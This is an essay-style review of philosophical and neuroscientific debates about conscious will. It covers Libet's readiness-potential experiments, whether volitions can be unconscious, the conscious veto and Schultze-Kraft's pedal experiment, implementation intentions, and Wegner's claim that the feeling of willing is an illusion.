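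This argument is better than the one about the brain deciding. Velmans and Frankfurt try to show that the press was still the woman's act, but even if they succeed, she could have been wrong about where it came from. Velmans accepts part of the argument, since he considers it an illusion that a conscious feeling makes the choice.

Ota's critics dispute what the experience is like. Terence Horgan holds that people experience *themselves* as the source of an action, which leaves open how the action came about inside them. Daniel Dennett and Richard Holton have suggested that people feel no cause behind their choices and mistake this for feeling that there is no cause. Ota replies that we don't feel the causes of a headache either, yet nobody says that a headache feels uncaused. But headaches may differ because people seldom watch for the moment one begins, whereas Libet told his participants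 to watch for their urges. Someone who watches closely and notices nothing before the urge is more likely to conclude that nothing came before it.

The participants' reports fit Ota's description badly. An urge that comes out of nowhere sounds like one that arrives in consciousness, which is close to what Libet thought he had found. If the participants experienced their urges that way, their experience was accurate on this point. Ota also acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied these reports in Libet's kind of experiment. We know them mostly from Libet's own summaries.

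Ota also argues for taking the experience seriously by supposing that people behaved exactly as they do now but lost all experience of acting and simply watched their bodies move. He thinks it absurd to say that they would have lost nothing that matters to freedom. He may be right, but the example shows at most that agents need *some* experience of acting, not that the experience must be right about how the action began. Similarly, people often recognise a friend in a crowd but are wrong about how they did it.

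The experience does seem to be right about something more basic, whether a movement is one's own. The woman with the cup of tea felt that her left hand's movements were hers and her right hand's were not, and on Frankfurt's and Bayne's accounts she was correct about both.

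## Can the volition behind an action be unconscious?

A movement can be a person's own even if the person is wrong about how it began. Suppose again that the command for the woman's key press goes out before she is conscious of intending to press. A volition, the kind of mental state that starts and guides voluntary actions, could have caused that command only if volitions can be unconscious.

Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal hold that volitions can be conscious or unconscious. Peter Carruthers holds that conscious will, as people usually conceive of it, has no place in human cognition. Bayne holds that volitions are always conscious, and John Searle has defended a related view.

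### A volition that becomes conscious late

Rosenthal (2008) argues in *Consciousness and its function* that a mental state is conscious when the person is suitably aware of being in it, because a state that a person is in no way aware of doesn't seem to be conscious. He thinks this awareness is a further thought, which philosophers call a higher-order thought because it is about another mental state. On this view, when the woman's volition is conscious, she has both the volition, with a content like "press now", and a thought that she wants to press now.

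The word "suitably" rules out indirect ways of becoming aware of a volition. If the experimenter told her that she was obviously eager to press the key, and she believed him, she would be aware of her volition, but that awareness would not make it conscious.

On this view, the thought that makes a volition conscious is distinct from the volition and can come later, so a volition can be unconscious when it triggers the motor command and become conscious a moment afterwards. This would explain why Libet found that brain activity preceded reported awareness. His participants could report a volition only once it was conscious, so W, the reported time of awareness, marks when the volition became conscious, not when it began. Mele similarly thinks that Libet's results look much less threatening to free will once we accept that a proximal intention need not be conscious.

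An unconscious volition would also have to be able to cause a particular action. Rosenthal argues that it could, because a volition causes a particular action because of its content, which doesn't depend on its being conscious. The woman's volition makes her press the key, and not scratch her ear, because it is a volition to press the key. People can introspect only their conscious volitions, so any feeling that their intentional actions always come from conscious volitions rests on a biased sample. An average of brain activity is biased in a similar way if it includes only recordings that ended in a movement.

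Roskies objected that, on this kind of view, hardly any intentions would be conscious, because people seldom think about their intentions while acting. Rosenthal can answer that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious themselves, since one becomes conscious only if the person has another thought about it. The woman could therefore have a thought about her volition without noticing the thought. This answer is consistent, but it means that nobody can check for these unconscious thoughts by introspection.

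His positive evidence is weaker, because the timing results fit his account but give it little support. He identified the readiness potential (RP) with the volition, and took the gap between the RP and W as the time the volition needs to become conscious. The accumulator model has since made the start of the RP a poor candidate for any decision. He could place the volition at the threshold crossing instead, but the crossing comes so close to W that the clock method cannot show whether there is a lag.

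### Could a conscious event be an act of will?

Carruthers argued in 2007 that acts of will are never conscious. Suppose a woman silently says to herself "Right, now" and then presses a key. The sentence is conscious, but Carruthers thinks it leads to the press only indirectly, because she has to unconsciously interpret it as a decision and she has to want to do what she has decided. An act of will would settle the matter without any further reasoning about whether to act. On this view, the sentence isn't an act of will, and whatever does settle the matter is unconscious.

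Bayne notes that Carruthers's claim was about how human minds are built, not about every possible mind. Carruthers later extended the claim, and in the Scientific American interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* he maintains that conscious thought and judgement, as well as conscious volition, are illusions.

Carruthers and Rosenthal both accept unconscious volitions, but they disagree about what a person becomes aware of. Rosenthal thinks the person becomes aware of the very state that sent the motor command, while Carruthers thinks she becomes aware of something else, such as a sentence said silently to herself, and interprets it as her decision. Banks and Isham found that a delayed beep after an action shifted the time people gave for their decisions. This fits Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves, but it concerns only when people think they decided.

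The weakness in Carruthers's argument is its requirement that an act of will need no help. A signed order moves money between bank accounts only because the clerks treat signatures as instructions, but the customer still settles the matter by signing. Similarly, the woman's general wish to carry out her decisions could be a background condition that is almost always met, rather than a further piece of reasoning. Carruthers needs to show that she reasons afresh each time, which is hard to believe for something as quick as a key press.

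### Why volitions might have to be conscious

The argument on the other side begins from the anarchic hand. Some representation of a goal starts and guides its movements, but they aren't the patient's own acts. Bayne infers that starting and guiding behaviour is not enough to make something a volition. It must also belong to the whole person, and he builds what he calls the master argument on this requirement:

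1. A volition belongs to the whole person.
2. Whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to feed into "central coordinating agency".
3. Nothing can feed into it except a conscious representation.
4. So no volition can be unconscious.

The term "central coordinating agency" comes from the philosopher Ian Phillips, who uses it as a placeholder for whatever systems underlie a person's own actions, as opposed to reflexes. On Bayne's reading, a representation contributes to it if it can come into rational contact with the person's judgements, intentions and desires. By "conscious" he means phenomenally conscious, so there must be something it is like to have the volition.

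He regards the first premise as self-evident, and his opponents can accept it. Rosenthal can say that the woman's unconscious volition belongs to her and not only to her motor cortex, just as her belief that Paris is in France belongs to her while she is thinking about lunch.

That belief creates a problem for the second premise. Bayne accepts that standing states, such as beliefs and long-term intentions, can be unconscious. These states also belong to the whole person, so by the second premise they must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency. But by the third premise, only conscious representations can. The natural reply is that an unconscious belief can contribute because it can produce a conscious thought when needed. But a volition that is about to become conscious has a similar ability, and this is the kind of volition Rosenthal describes.

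Bayne could reply that the second premise requires a *direct* contribution from anything that exists only while it is active, as volitions do. Beliefs would then be exempt because they persist when nothing is happening in the mind. This repairs the argument, but the argument then depends entirely on the third premise, and we need a reason to think that an active but unconscious state can't contribute directly.

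He finds some support in a case of absent-mindedness. Pete usually takes his son Oscar to kindergarten on the way to work. One day the kindergarten is closed and Oscar has to come to the office, but Pete is thinking about his job and leaves him asleep in a hot car, where Oscar dies. Pete was conscious of parking and walking away, but his knowledge that Oscar was in the back never became conscious, so it didn't stop him. The example shows how much can depend on a thought becoming conscious, but it doesn't show that the knowledge could have stopped him only by becoming conscious, because here it neither became conscious nor affected what he did.

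### Does only conscious information reach the whole person?

If "conscious" meant access conscious, the third premise would be close to true by definition, since access consciousness is just this kind of availability. If it means phenomenally conscious, the premise is a substantial claim. Bayne's defense starts with perception. Unseen stimuli can speed up or slow down responses, but people seem to need to experience something before they can weigh it against what they know and want. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Ned Block, who said that phenomenal consciousness appears to "grease the wheels" of access. But this implies only that phenomenal consciousness helps access, while the premise requires that access be impossible without it.

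An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby seems to support him. Participants saw a word such as "reason" and then had to complete "rea–" with a different word. They mostly succeeded when they had consciously seen the first word. When it was masked or shown too briefly, they reported seeing nothing and tended to complete the stem with that same word. The unseen word influenced their answer, but they could not use it to follow the instruction.

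Rosenthal replies that the participants didn't fail to do what they intended, which was to avoid a word they had seen, because as far as they knew they had seen none. He is right that the result concerns perception and not volition, since nothing suggests that an unconscious volition failed to take effect. Still, it is a clear example of information affecting what a person does without being available to the person, and Bayne's argument requires volitions to be like perceptions in this respect.

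*Unconscious Perception, Action, and the Problem of Attribution* (Zięba, 2024) collects evidence on the other side. People who make a mistake without noticing it still show some of the changes in behaviour that normally follow a noticed mistake. Joshua Shepherd and Myrto Mylopoulos conclude from this that unconscious perception can contribute coherently to control, which they think is all that central coordinating agency requires. In another study, images that people could not consciously see affected where they directed their attention, and the effect depended on the viewer's gender and sexual orientation. That looks more like a response to what the person wants than a reflex.

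Phillips counts such effects as reflexes because they happen whatever the person intends. An unseen picture of a tomato may make a hungry person quicker to notice tomatoes, but it won't lead to a decision to grab one. Zięba answers that a perception can guide an action without starting it, by making the action faster or better aimed. He proposes that a perception helps guide an action if its content helps make sense of why the action occurred or how the person carried it out.

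This is a reasonable standard for perception, but it doesn't help much with volition. A volition has to start an action as well as shape it. If an unconscious perception only adjusts an action that a person has consciously set out to do, it isn't an example of unconscious volition. The same goes for the corrections people make to a reach without noticing that the target has moved.

Both sides also face a problem of method. Researchers usually decide whether a perception was conscious by asking people to report it, and reporting is itself something the whole person does. People can normally report a perception that can feed into central coordinating agency, so researchers would class it as conscious. The pattern Bayne appeals to is therefore partly a result of how researchers sort cases, and it would appear even if the experience had no effect and only the perception's availability to central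 agency mattered.

Schlosser's *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* gives a reason to suspect that availability is what enables a state to guide action. A state starts and guides action through its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. What the state feels like can matter only by giving it such a role. If an unfelt state could have the same role, it could guide action just as well, so Bayne has to say that no unfelt state could have that role.

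That is a very strong claim, and he needs it because he says the question is whether the nature of volition allows unconscious cases, not whether a particular kind of mind has them. Even perfect evidence that human beings can use only conscious information in this way would show that human volitions are conscious, not that unconscious volitions are impossible. In a separate paper, *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, Shepherd and Bayne warn that false assumptions and a lack of clarity hold back research on what consciousness does.

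A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, argues that unconscious processes are mostly specialised, so each uses only some of the relevant information, and that they work by association without regard to logical form. Lumer concludes that they can make simple decisions correctly but not complex ones, which require combining many considerations. Rosenthal disagrees, citing experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people made better complex consumer choices after unconscious deliberation. If Lumer is right, consciousness matters a great deal for choosing a career but perhaps not for choosing when to press a key, which involves almost no considerations.

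### Do unconscious goals start flexible behaviour?

A counterexample to the third premise would have to be an unconscious state that starts a piece of behaviour and guides it in the light of what the person knows. Psychologists who study priming believe they have found such states. In a typical experiment, participants first do a task that exposes them to words connected with, say, rudeness or helping, and are then more likely to be rude or to help in a task that seems unrelated. Lumer lists other examples, such as people who walk more slowly after unconscious priming with stereotypes of the elderly.

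Rudeness takes different forms in a queue and at a dinner party, so a word could hardly trigger it the way a tap on the knee triggers a kick. Many researchers therefore think that the words activate a *goal*, which the person pursues using beliefs about the situation. They call this automatic goal pursuit. Schlosser points out that such a goal representation plays the same role as an intention in starting and guiding action.

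The philosopher Neil Levy doubts this interpretation because he thinks primes only affect how people do what they are already doing, as when participants work harder at a puzzle they had already agreed to do after seeing words about achievement. Schlosser accepts this for many of the classic findings, but not for experiments in which unseen primes lead people to cooperate or help.

The more serious doubt is whether the effects are real. Several attempts to repeat the best-known experiments failed or found significantly smaller effects. Schlosser, drawing on research up to about 2017, thinks there is probably some real effect, because a very large body of other studies supports the findings. But if researchers mostly published the experiments that worked, many supporting studies would exist even if the effects were not real. A real but tiny effect would also be poor evidence that an unconscious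 goal had controlled someone's behaviour. The priming studies are therefore too weak to refute the third premise, and the Dijksterhuis experiments deserve similar caution until independent laboratories have confirmed them.

A better experiment would test whether a primed goal responds to new reasons. Researchers could prime people to be helpful and then tell half of them that the person they are about to help has asked to be left alone. If those told this adjusted their behaviour without ever becoming aware of wanting to help, the goal would be responsive to what they knew. If they kept trying to help, their behaviour would look more like the anarchic hand.

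### Pacing, expertise and the readiness potential

People pace around a room while lost in thought, doodle during phone calls and tap their feet to music. The philosopher Kent Bach called these "minimal actions". They are things people do, but they seem to involve no conscious volition.

Bayne attributes absent-minded pacing to the person, unlike the movements of an anarchic hand, because the pacing responds to what the person knows. For example, the person would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner. He argues that the person is conscious of the pacing, faintly and in the background, as one can be conscious of something without attending to it.

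Zięba thinks this doesn't match experience, since people often notice that they are tapping a foot only long after they started. Bayne can reply that they were aware of it but forgot. He mentions David Armstrong's long-distance truck driver, who "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road, though he may well have experienced it at the time. But no report could count against this reply, because anyone who denies having been aware may have forgotten.

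Cunning (1999), in *Agency and Consciousness*, argues against Searle that people can act without being at all aware of what they are doing. Searle distinguished a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is part of the action itself. In his view, someone who starts pacing on the spur of the moment has no prior intention, but every action includes an intention in action. On Cunning's reading, Searle also held that every action includes consciousness of what one is doing. Cunning argues that a theory that leaves out actions without this awareness also misses something important about autonomy, self-knowledge and responsibility.

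I agree with the point about self-knowledge. Suppose a man is surprised when his wife tells him that he is humming again. He has learned something about what *he* was doing. If the humming had merely happened in him, like a rumbling stomach, he could not have learned that. He could also decide to stop, or ask himself why he always hums when her mother visits. If awareness is part of every action, then either he already knew he was humming or he wasn't acting, and neither description fits his surprise very well.

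A defender of conscious volition could instead say that humming is an action with no volition behind it. Zięba notes that some philosophers use such cases to argue that no mental activity is essential to acting. This would save the claim that all volitions are conscious but make it less important, because if people can act without a volition, a command with no volition behind it could still be part of something the woman did.

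Experts pose a different problem, because many seem to act well with little awareness of their movements, and attending to the details can spoil their performance. Bayne answers that expertise makes each volition cover more of the action. A beginner at the piano has a volition for each finger movement, whereas a concert pianist has one for the whole phrase, and her finger movements have become subpersonal details. She still knows what she is doing, and her volitions are as conscious as the beginner's.

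This works for details of execution, but some unconscious processes in experts select what to do as well as how to do it. The neuroscientist John Krakauer calls these intelligent reflexes. A trained person unconsciously picks and starts the right response to the situation. For example, a tennis player may return a serve down the line because her opponent has drifted to the other side, and become aware of the choice only as the ball leaves her racket. We praise her, not her nervous system, for that choice. Bayne could say that her conscious volition was to win the point and the direction of the shot was a detail. But if we call any choice that turns out to be unconscious a detail, no evidence could count against the claim that volitions are conscious.

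The readiness potential (RP) is the least troubling of these cases for Bayne. Someone might cite it as an example of an unconscious volition, but Bayne offers two other interpretations. One, which he takes from Mele, is that the RP reflects an urge or inclination, which need not lead to a movement. The other is that the RP is largely an averaging artefact and doesn't correspond to any mental state of the person.

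The idea of an unconscious urge half a second before the movement fits badly with the rest of his view. He groups urges with volitions, as states that exist only while they are active, and suggests that we should perhaps be as sceptical of unconscious pains and judgements as of unconscious volitions. The averaging explanation avoids this problem and has better evidence. But it removes only the early candidate for an unconscious volition, and the threshold crossing, which comes later, is still a candidate.

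Rosenthal also argues, without relying on the RP, that if a state is conscious because the person is aware of it, then being conscious can't be essential to the state, any more than being looked at is essential to a tree. Bayne rejects the comparison, citing Ernest Sosa's observation that being conscious *of* one's conscious states may be like smiling one's smiles, where the smile is not a separate thing that the smiling is directed at. Bayne also points out that the versions of the theory most closely linked to neuroscience relate computational states inside the brain, not thoughts of the whole person, so they don't imply anything about whether a person can have an unconscious volition. Both replies block Rosenthal's argument without showing that his theory is false.

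### When automatic behaviour is intentional

Schlosser asks a slightly different question, whether an action can be *intentional* when the person is not aware of any intention behind it. This matters because psychologists have claimed that most behaviour is automatic. He cites one estimate that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour. If intentional action always required conscious control, people would do very little intentionally.

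The standard theory of action avoids this result by requiring only that the person *could* become conscious of the intention. Davidson's cook, who adds a spice without thinking, could tell us why he did it if we asked. Schlosser thinks this is not enough. He thinks we call the cook's act intentional partly because we assume he has done it many times before, sometimes on purpose. If a man with no such history found himself adding spice to a stew, his behaviour would seem very odd.

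He therefore proposes that an action is intentional if a conscious intention starts and guides it, or if it comes from a habit that the person either formed by acting with conscious intent or acquired in some other way and later consciously endorsed. An action that comes from such a habit is *derivatively* intentional, provided the person still has access to the intention and is still willing to endorse it.

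Suppose a man turns right at the same junction every morning on his way to work, sometimes without noticing the junction. On this account, he turns intentionally even when he doesn't notice, because he formed the habit by turning there on purpose. By contrast, if he is curt with a stranger because of a stereotype he absorbed from the people around him, and he has never been aware of the goal or endorsed it, his behaviour is goal-directed but not intentional.

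This is a sensible compromise, and it explains why habits seem to be ours in a way that the effects of a prime do not. It has some difficulty accounting for the tennis player, who may choose a shot she has never played from that position. Schlosser counts the small routines within a skilled activity as derivatively intentional because he thinks they are always habitual, but a good player's choices are often new.

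He also leaves open what to call the state that starts an automatic action. We could reserve the word "intention" for states that people form consciously, or recognise two kinds of intention. The dispute about unconscious volitions is partly about this choice of words, but whether an unconscious state can respond to everything a person knows and wants is a question about how minds work.

### What each account implies about the key press

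Suppose once more that the woman's command goes out shortly before she is conscious of intending to press.

| Account | What sent the command | What she then becomes conscious of |
|---|---|---|
| Mele and Rosenthal | A volition that was not yet conscious | The same volition |
| Carruthers | An unconscious decision | Something else, which she interprets as her decision |
| Bayne | A volition that was faintly conscious already, or no volition | A volition she had not attended to, or one that came too late to send the command |
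| Schlosser | An automatic process serving a task she consciously took on | An intention that was accessible all along |

Mele and Rosenthal treat the key press as an ordinary intentional action and only the subject's report of its timing as misleading. Carruthers can agree that she acted, but he thinks a conscious intention would not have sent the command even if it had come a full second earlier. Schlosser can count the press as derivatively intentional, since the subject has pressed keys on purpose all her life and is pressing this one as part of a task she agreed to. Searle's view, as Cunning describes it, requires her to be conscious of what she is doing as part of the action. She is conscious of it before her finger goes down, though perhaps not when the action begins.

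Bayne has the most to explain. He can say that she was faintly conscious of her volition before the time she reported, which would mean that the command did not precede awareness. Or he can treat the press as he treats the pianist's phrase: while she waits, she has a conscious volition to carry out the task, and her brain determines the exact moment of the press. The second reply is better because it doesn't rely on awareness that nobody can detect, and it fits the accumulator model, in which her agreement to press moves her toward pressing and noise determines when she does.

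His view would be in real difficulty if learning something new, such as that pressing would now give the experimenter an electric shock, stopped a command that was about to go out, before the woman was conscious of any intention to press. The state behind that command would have responded to what she knew while it was still unconscious. By his own standard it would have belonged to her, and it would have been an unconscious volition.

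## What can consciousness do once an action is being prepared?

Suppose the woman at her desk feels an urge to press the key, then notices that the experimenter has left the room, and holds off. Libet thought the common experience of not acting on an urge left a role for consciousness. In his account, unconscious brain activity starts the process that leads to a movement, but the conscious will can still stop it, a power he called a veto. Libet (1999) described unconscious initiatives as "bubbling up" in the brain, with the conscious will selecting which go forward and which are aborted.

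By Libet's corrected figure, the woman becomes aware of wanting to press 150 ms before her muscles become active. He thought the rest of the cortex could no longer stop the movement in the last 50 ms, which leaves her about 100 ms to veto it.

Libet could not record vetoes of spontaneous urges because a cancelled movement leaves no muscle activity to line the recordings up with, so he asked participants to prepare to flex at a prearranged clock position but then not to move. A drift like the readiness potential (RP) built up and then faded about 150 to 250 ms before the prearranged time, which he took as the sign of a veto.

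But these participants knew from the start that they were not going to flex, so they probably never had an intention to veto. An article in New Humanist suggests that the drift came instead from an urge, or from getting ready to move, as the appointed time approached. If such a drift can occur without a decision to flex, the drift in Libet's main experiment may not have reflected a decision either. This reading removes his evidence for the veto, but it also weakens the result that led him to propose it.

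### Does the veto begin unconsciously too?

Velmans asked why the decision to veto should not begin unconsciously, as Libet thought the urge to act did. Libet accepted that if the veto began and developed unconsciously, it would be an unconscious choice that the person then became aware of, but he denied that this had to be so. He replied that unconscious processes might supply the considerations a person is aware of without specifying what the person decides.

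Velmans gave three answers. The first is that an experience can seem to arise from nowhere even when brain processing precedes it. People seem to feel a touch the moment it happens, but Libet himself had found that the brain needs at least 200 ms of processing before a touch becomes conscious.

The second answer is that, on Libet's figures, a simple wish to flex the wrist takes about 350 ms to develop, but a decision to veto it has only 150 ms, even though the veto may require weighing the consequences. It would be odd if the harder task took less than half as long. This was a good argument against Libet, but it relies on his assumption that the wish starts developing when the RP begins. On the accumulator model, the start of the RP marks no particular event, so the 350 ms is not evidence of how long a wish takes to develop.

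The third is that holding still also takes preparation. In one experiment, adults and children lifted a single finger while trying to keep the others still. The voltage before the movement was more positive when they succeeded, and Velmans took this to mean that the brain prepares to inhibit movements before the person is aware of it. Libet objected that these people were suppressing stray movements, not cancelling an intended one. Velmans agreed, so the evidence does not settle the question.

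Libet explained the veto by proposing that consciousness is a non-physical field that arises from brain activity and can control it. Most scientists who study the veto reject this. For example, *Predict or classify*, a paper on decoding brain signals, treats the veto as something that specific brain networks carry out.

A veto with no prior causes would not help the woman anyway. She holds off because the experimenter has left the room, and an uncaused decision would not be based on that reason, much as Levy argued about conscious interventions in general. A better reply for Libet would have been that, even if the process that stops her begins unconsciously, her awareness of the urge or of the empty room could help trigger it. Consciousness would then have helped to stop the movement without the veto being uncaused.

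Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for brain activity that precedes a decision to hold back. Depending on the colour of a cue, participants had to press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, or choose between the two. The delay stood in for a veto. The researchers rewarded fast presses on the trials that demanded speed, so that holding back would take effort.

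In the 13 people whose EEG was analysed, the voltage at the crown of the head before the cue was more negative when they then chose to press fast than when they chose to delay. This difference did not appear when the cue told them what to do. The choice seems to have depended partly on the brain's state before the cue.

The title claims more than this. The difference was an average across trials, and the evidence for it was modest (p = 0.024 in the clearer of two time windows, with no correction for multiple tests). The researchers also counted the slower half of each person's free choices as decisions to delay. Some of these may have been lapses of attention, though the researchers argue that a typical gap of 600 ms is too long for that. A bias before a choice also leaves room for something conscious to affect the choice before it is made.

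### Stopping on a red light

To find out how late people can stop a spontaneous movement, an experimenter has to signal them while they are preparing it. Tones played at random moments seldom come at the right time. Schultze-Kraft and his colleagues used a computer to detect the preparation as it happened. They published the experiment in 2016 as *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, and Schultze-Kraft also describes it in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016).

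Ten people played what the researchers called a duel. Each sat with one foot in front of a pedal. When a circle on a screen turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked. If the circle turned red, they had to keep still. They won by pressing while the circle was green and lost by pressing after it had turned red.

In the first stage, the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish between EEG from the last 1.2 seconds before a movement and EEG from before the trial began. In the second stage, the program turned the light red whenever it detected a readiness potential (RP), but nobody told the participants. Before the third stage, the researchers told them that a computer was trying to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

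| How the trial ended | Random red light | Computer, participants not told | Computer, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after it turned red | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Once people knew about the computer, they beat it no more often than before, and their average RP kept the same shape. They may have needed more practice, since each made only about a hundred movements in the last stage.

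If a red light came when the muscles were already active, people usually finished the press. If it came in the 200 ms before that, they began to move but could often stop before pressing the pedal. If it came earlier still, they hardly ever moved. Schultze-Kraft therefore put the point of no return at about 200 ms before the muscles become active.

As in the probe experiments, a trial without a movement may or may not have been a cancellation. The researchers checked this in two ways. In one, the program left the light green in 40% of the trials in the later stages and recorded when it would have turned it red. Many of these detections came more than 200 ms before a movement, so some of the real red lights must have come that early too.

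They also looked for a weakening of brain rhythms that occurs when people prepare a movement and is largely independent of the RP. A second program detected signs of this weakening before red lights that no movement followed, with 59% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the random lights in the first stage. People had therefore cancelled some movements they had been preparing early on, though the rest of these red lights may have been false alarms.

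This is strong evidence that the RP, once it begins, does not inevitably lead to a movement. If it did, people would have moved even when the lights came half a second early.

The point of no return, about 200 ms before the muscles responded, is the last moment at which the red light could prevent a movement. Schultze-Kraft explains the 200 ms as the time people need to see the light and stop, which is also about how long they take in experiments where a signal tells them to cancel a response. The motor command had probably not yet left the brain at that point, because a signal takes only about 25 to 30 ms to travel from the motor cortex to the calf.

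Verbaarschot and colleagues report that Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used tones, got a different figure for the point, about 130 ms. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), the point probably varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify for a single movement.

In the pooled studies, people reported the urge to move 122 ms before their muscles became active. If the woman needed 200 ms to stop, she would notice the urge too late to keep her finger from moving. The people with the pedal could still abort a press partway because it took them about 300 ms from the first muscle activity, whereas a key registers a press after about 60 ms. But the woman's own veto might be faster, because she does not have to see and recognise a light first. How much faster is hard to measure, because no external signal marks when the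 veto starts.

### What does the stopping?

The duel shows that people can stop a movement that their brains are already preparing, but not that consciousness stops it. Schultze-Kraft points out that the signals came from outside, unlike the vetoes Libet had in mind, and nobody asked participants when they became aware of the light. A trained driver can brake for a red light before thinking about it, and the participants may have stopped in the same way. Schultze-Kraft also cites work by Hughes and colleagues suggesting that stimuli people do not consciously see can start to inhibit a movement.

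The early cancellations are a particular problem for Libet's account, in which a conscious veto begins with awareness of the urge to move. If the light came 400 ms before a movement would have begun, most participants would not yet have noticed an urge, going by the usual reports, so they stopped the movement without first being aware of wanting to make it.

Self-generated vetoes would be a more direct test, but an experimenter has to trust people to decide to move and then change their minds at the last instant, without having planned to. Schultze-Kraft thinks this is unnatural, and that if early brain activity can influence a decision to move, it can presumably also influence a decision not to.

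These participants' earlier agreement to follow the instructions, like that of Libet's participants, is a much easier conscious contribution to identify. However automatically they stopped, they were doing what they had consciously agreed to do.

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* also argues that the veto is limited because doing the right thing sometimes requires a positive act. Someone who sees a stranger fall has to help, not just suppress a bad impulse. If consciousness matters for such acts, it has to do more than veto actions.

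### Deciding in advance

"If the circle turns red, I will keep my foot still" is an example of what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. A goal intention has the form "I intend to do X". An implementation intention adds when, where or how, usually as an if-then plan of the form "If situation Y arises, I will do X". According to Gollwitzer, such plans work because thinking about the situation in advance makes it easier to notice when it arrives, and linking it to an action lets the situation prompt the action quickly, without further deliberation.

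Woodward's *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action* describes a similar habit. A man who keeps reaching for his phone while driving trains himself to squeeze the steering wheel whenever the phone vibrates. Eventually he does this even when his attention is elsewhere, so the squeeze is the kind of habit Schlosser counts as derivatively intentional.

In *Effective Intentions* (2009), Mele uses Gollwitzer's research to argue that conscious intentions make a difference to what people do. In one study, women intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. All of those who had also written down when and where they would do it reported doing so, compared with 53% of those who had not. In another, patients in drug withdrawal had to write a short curriculum vitae by 5 p.m. Of those who had planned when and where to write it, 80% did so, compared with none of those who had instead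 planned when and where to eat lunch.

Most effects are smaller. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found an average effect of d = 0.65, which means someone with a plan typically did better than about 74% of the people without one. Later reviews of particular behaviours have often found smaller effects, such as about 0.3 for physical exercise. Small studies are also more likely to be published if their results are striking. In a large field experiment that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in 2011, a letter prompting employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%. The prompt cost almost nothing, so the gain is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the difference between 53% and 100%.

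Mele's argument requires only that conscious plans have some effect on action, and the evidence for that is good. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so the plans, rather than differences between the people, explain why more of those who made them acted. People formed the plans consciously, by thinking about them and often writing them down. If conscious intentions never made a difference, the same proportion of each group should have acted.

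### Does the plan work because it is conscious?

One objection is that every conscious intention has a basis in the brain, and that this basis alone causes the action. On this view, the women's plans existed as changes in their brains that later caused them to act, and being conscious of the plans made no difference.

The objection can mean two things. The first is the general philosophical claim that if a brain state is enough to cause a movement, no mental state can cause it as well. Mele treats this as a problem about how anything mental can have effects, which these experiments did not create. It would apply equally to pain making someone let go of a hot pan, and, as with determinism, it does not depend on when awareness occurs. Someone who believes that conscious intentions are brain states, or consist in them, can say that the intention and its neural basis cause the movement together,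 as a single cause.

The other meaning is more damaging, because a plan may work through its content, as Rosenthal thinks volitions do, whether or not the person is conscious of it. The experiments do not test this. Both groups of women were conscious of a goal, but only one also had a detailed plan. To isolate the effect of consciousness, researchers would have to give two groups the same plan and make only one aware of it, and it is far from clear how they could give people an unconscious plan to visit a clinic on Tuesday at ten.

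That difficulty is some evidence in Mele's favour. The usual way to give a person a new and specific plan is to have them think about it, which suggests that consciousness ordinarily plays a part in forming such plans. This doesn't settle whether the plan must also be conscious when the time comes to act, but Gollwitzer's account suggests that often it need not be. A woman who has planned to examine herself after her Sunday shower may start before she has thought about it, and her motor commands would still be carrying out a decision she made consciously.

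Mele's case is therefore strong for distal intentions, such as the woman's agreement to press the key, but it provides no evidence that a conscious proximal intention triggers the motor command.

### Wegner and the feeling of willing

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that unconscious processes produce both the thought of an action and the action itself. In his account, when the thought comes just before the action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious, the person infers that the thought caused the action and so feels that they willed it.

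Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999. A participant and a second person, secretly working for the researchers, rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor slowly around a screen of pictures of small objects, stopping about every half minute. Through headphones, the participant heard music and occasional words, while the other person sometimes heard instructions to stop on a particular object.

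On these forced stops, the participant heard the name of the object, such as "swan", 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the other person stopped the cursor on it, or one second after. Participants then rated how far they had intended the stop, on a scale from 0 to 100. Although the other person had made the stop, the ratings varied with the timing of the word. They were roughly 60 or more when it came one or five seconds before the stop, and around 45 when it came 30 seconds before or one second after.

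The effect is smaller than some retellings imply. Participants knew that two people were moving the mouse, so they had reason to be unsure who had stopped it, and a rating near 60 is not a firm conviction. Even the lower ratings were well above zero. Each participant also had only a few forced stops. Hearing "swan" makes someone think of a swan, which is different from intending to stop on one.

The best-known follow-ups to the 1999 study used different methods instead of repeating it. In 2004, Wegner and colleagues had participants watch themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where the participants' own would normally be. Participants felt more control over the arms if they heard each instruction before the arms carried it out, though their average ratings stayed in the lower half of the scale. In 2005, Henk Aarts and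 colleagues found that people felt more responsible for where a moving square stopped if that position had briefly flashed on the screen beforehand. These experiments support the idea that a matching thought beforehand increases the feeling of control. They give weaker support for the size of the 1999 effect, which needs direct repetition with more people. Research on unseen primes also has a poor replication record generally.

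### Mistaken feelings and idle intentions

Wegner drew a much larger conclusion, that the experience of conscious will does not show us what causes our actions. His experiments support this conclusion, but not the separate claim many readers think he established, that conscious intentions never cause our actions.

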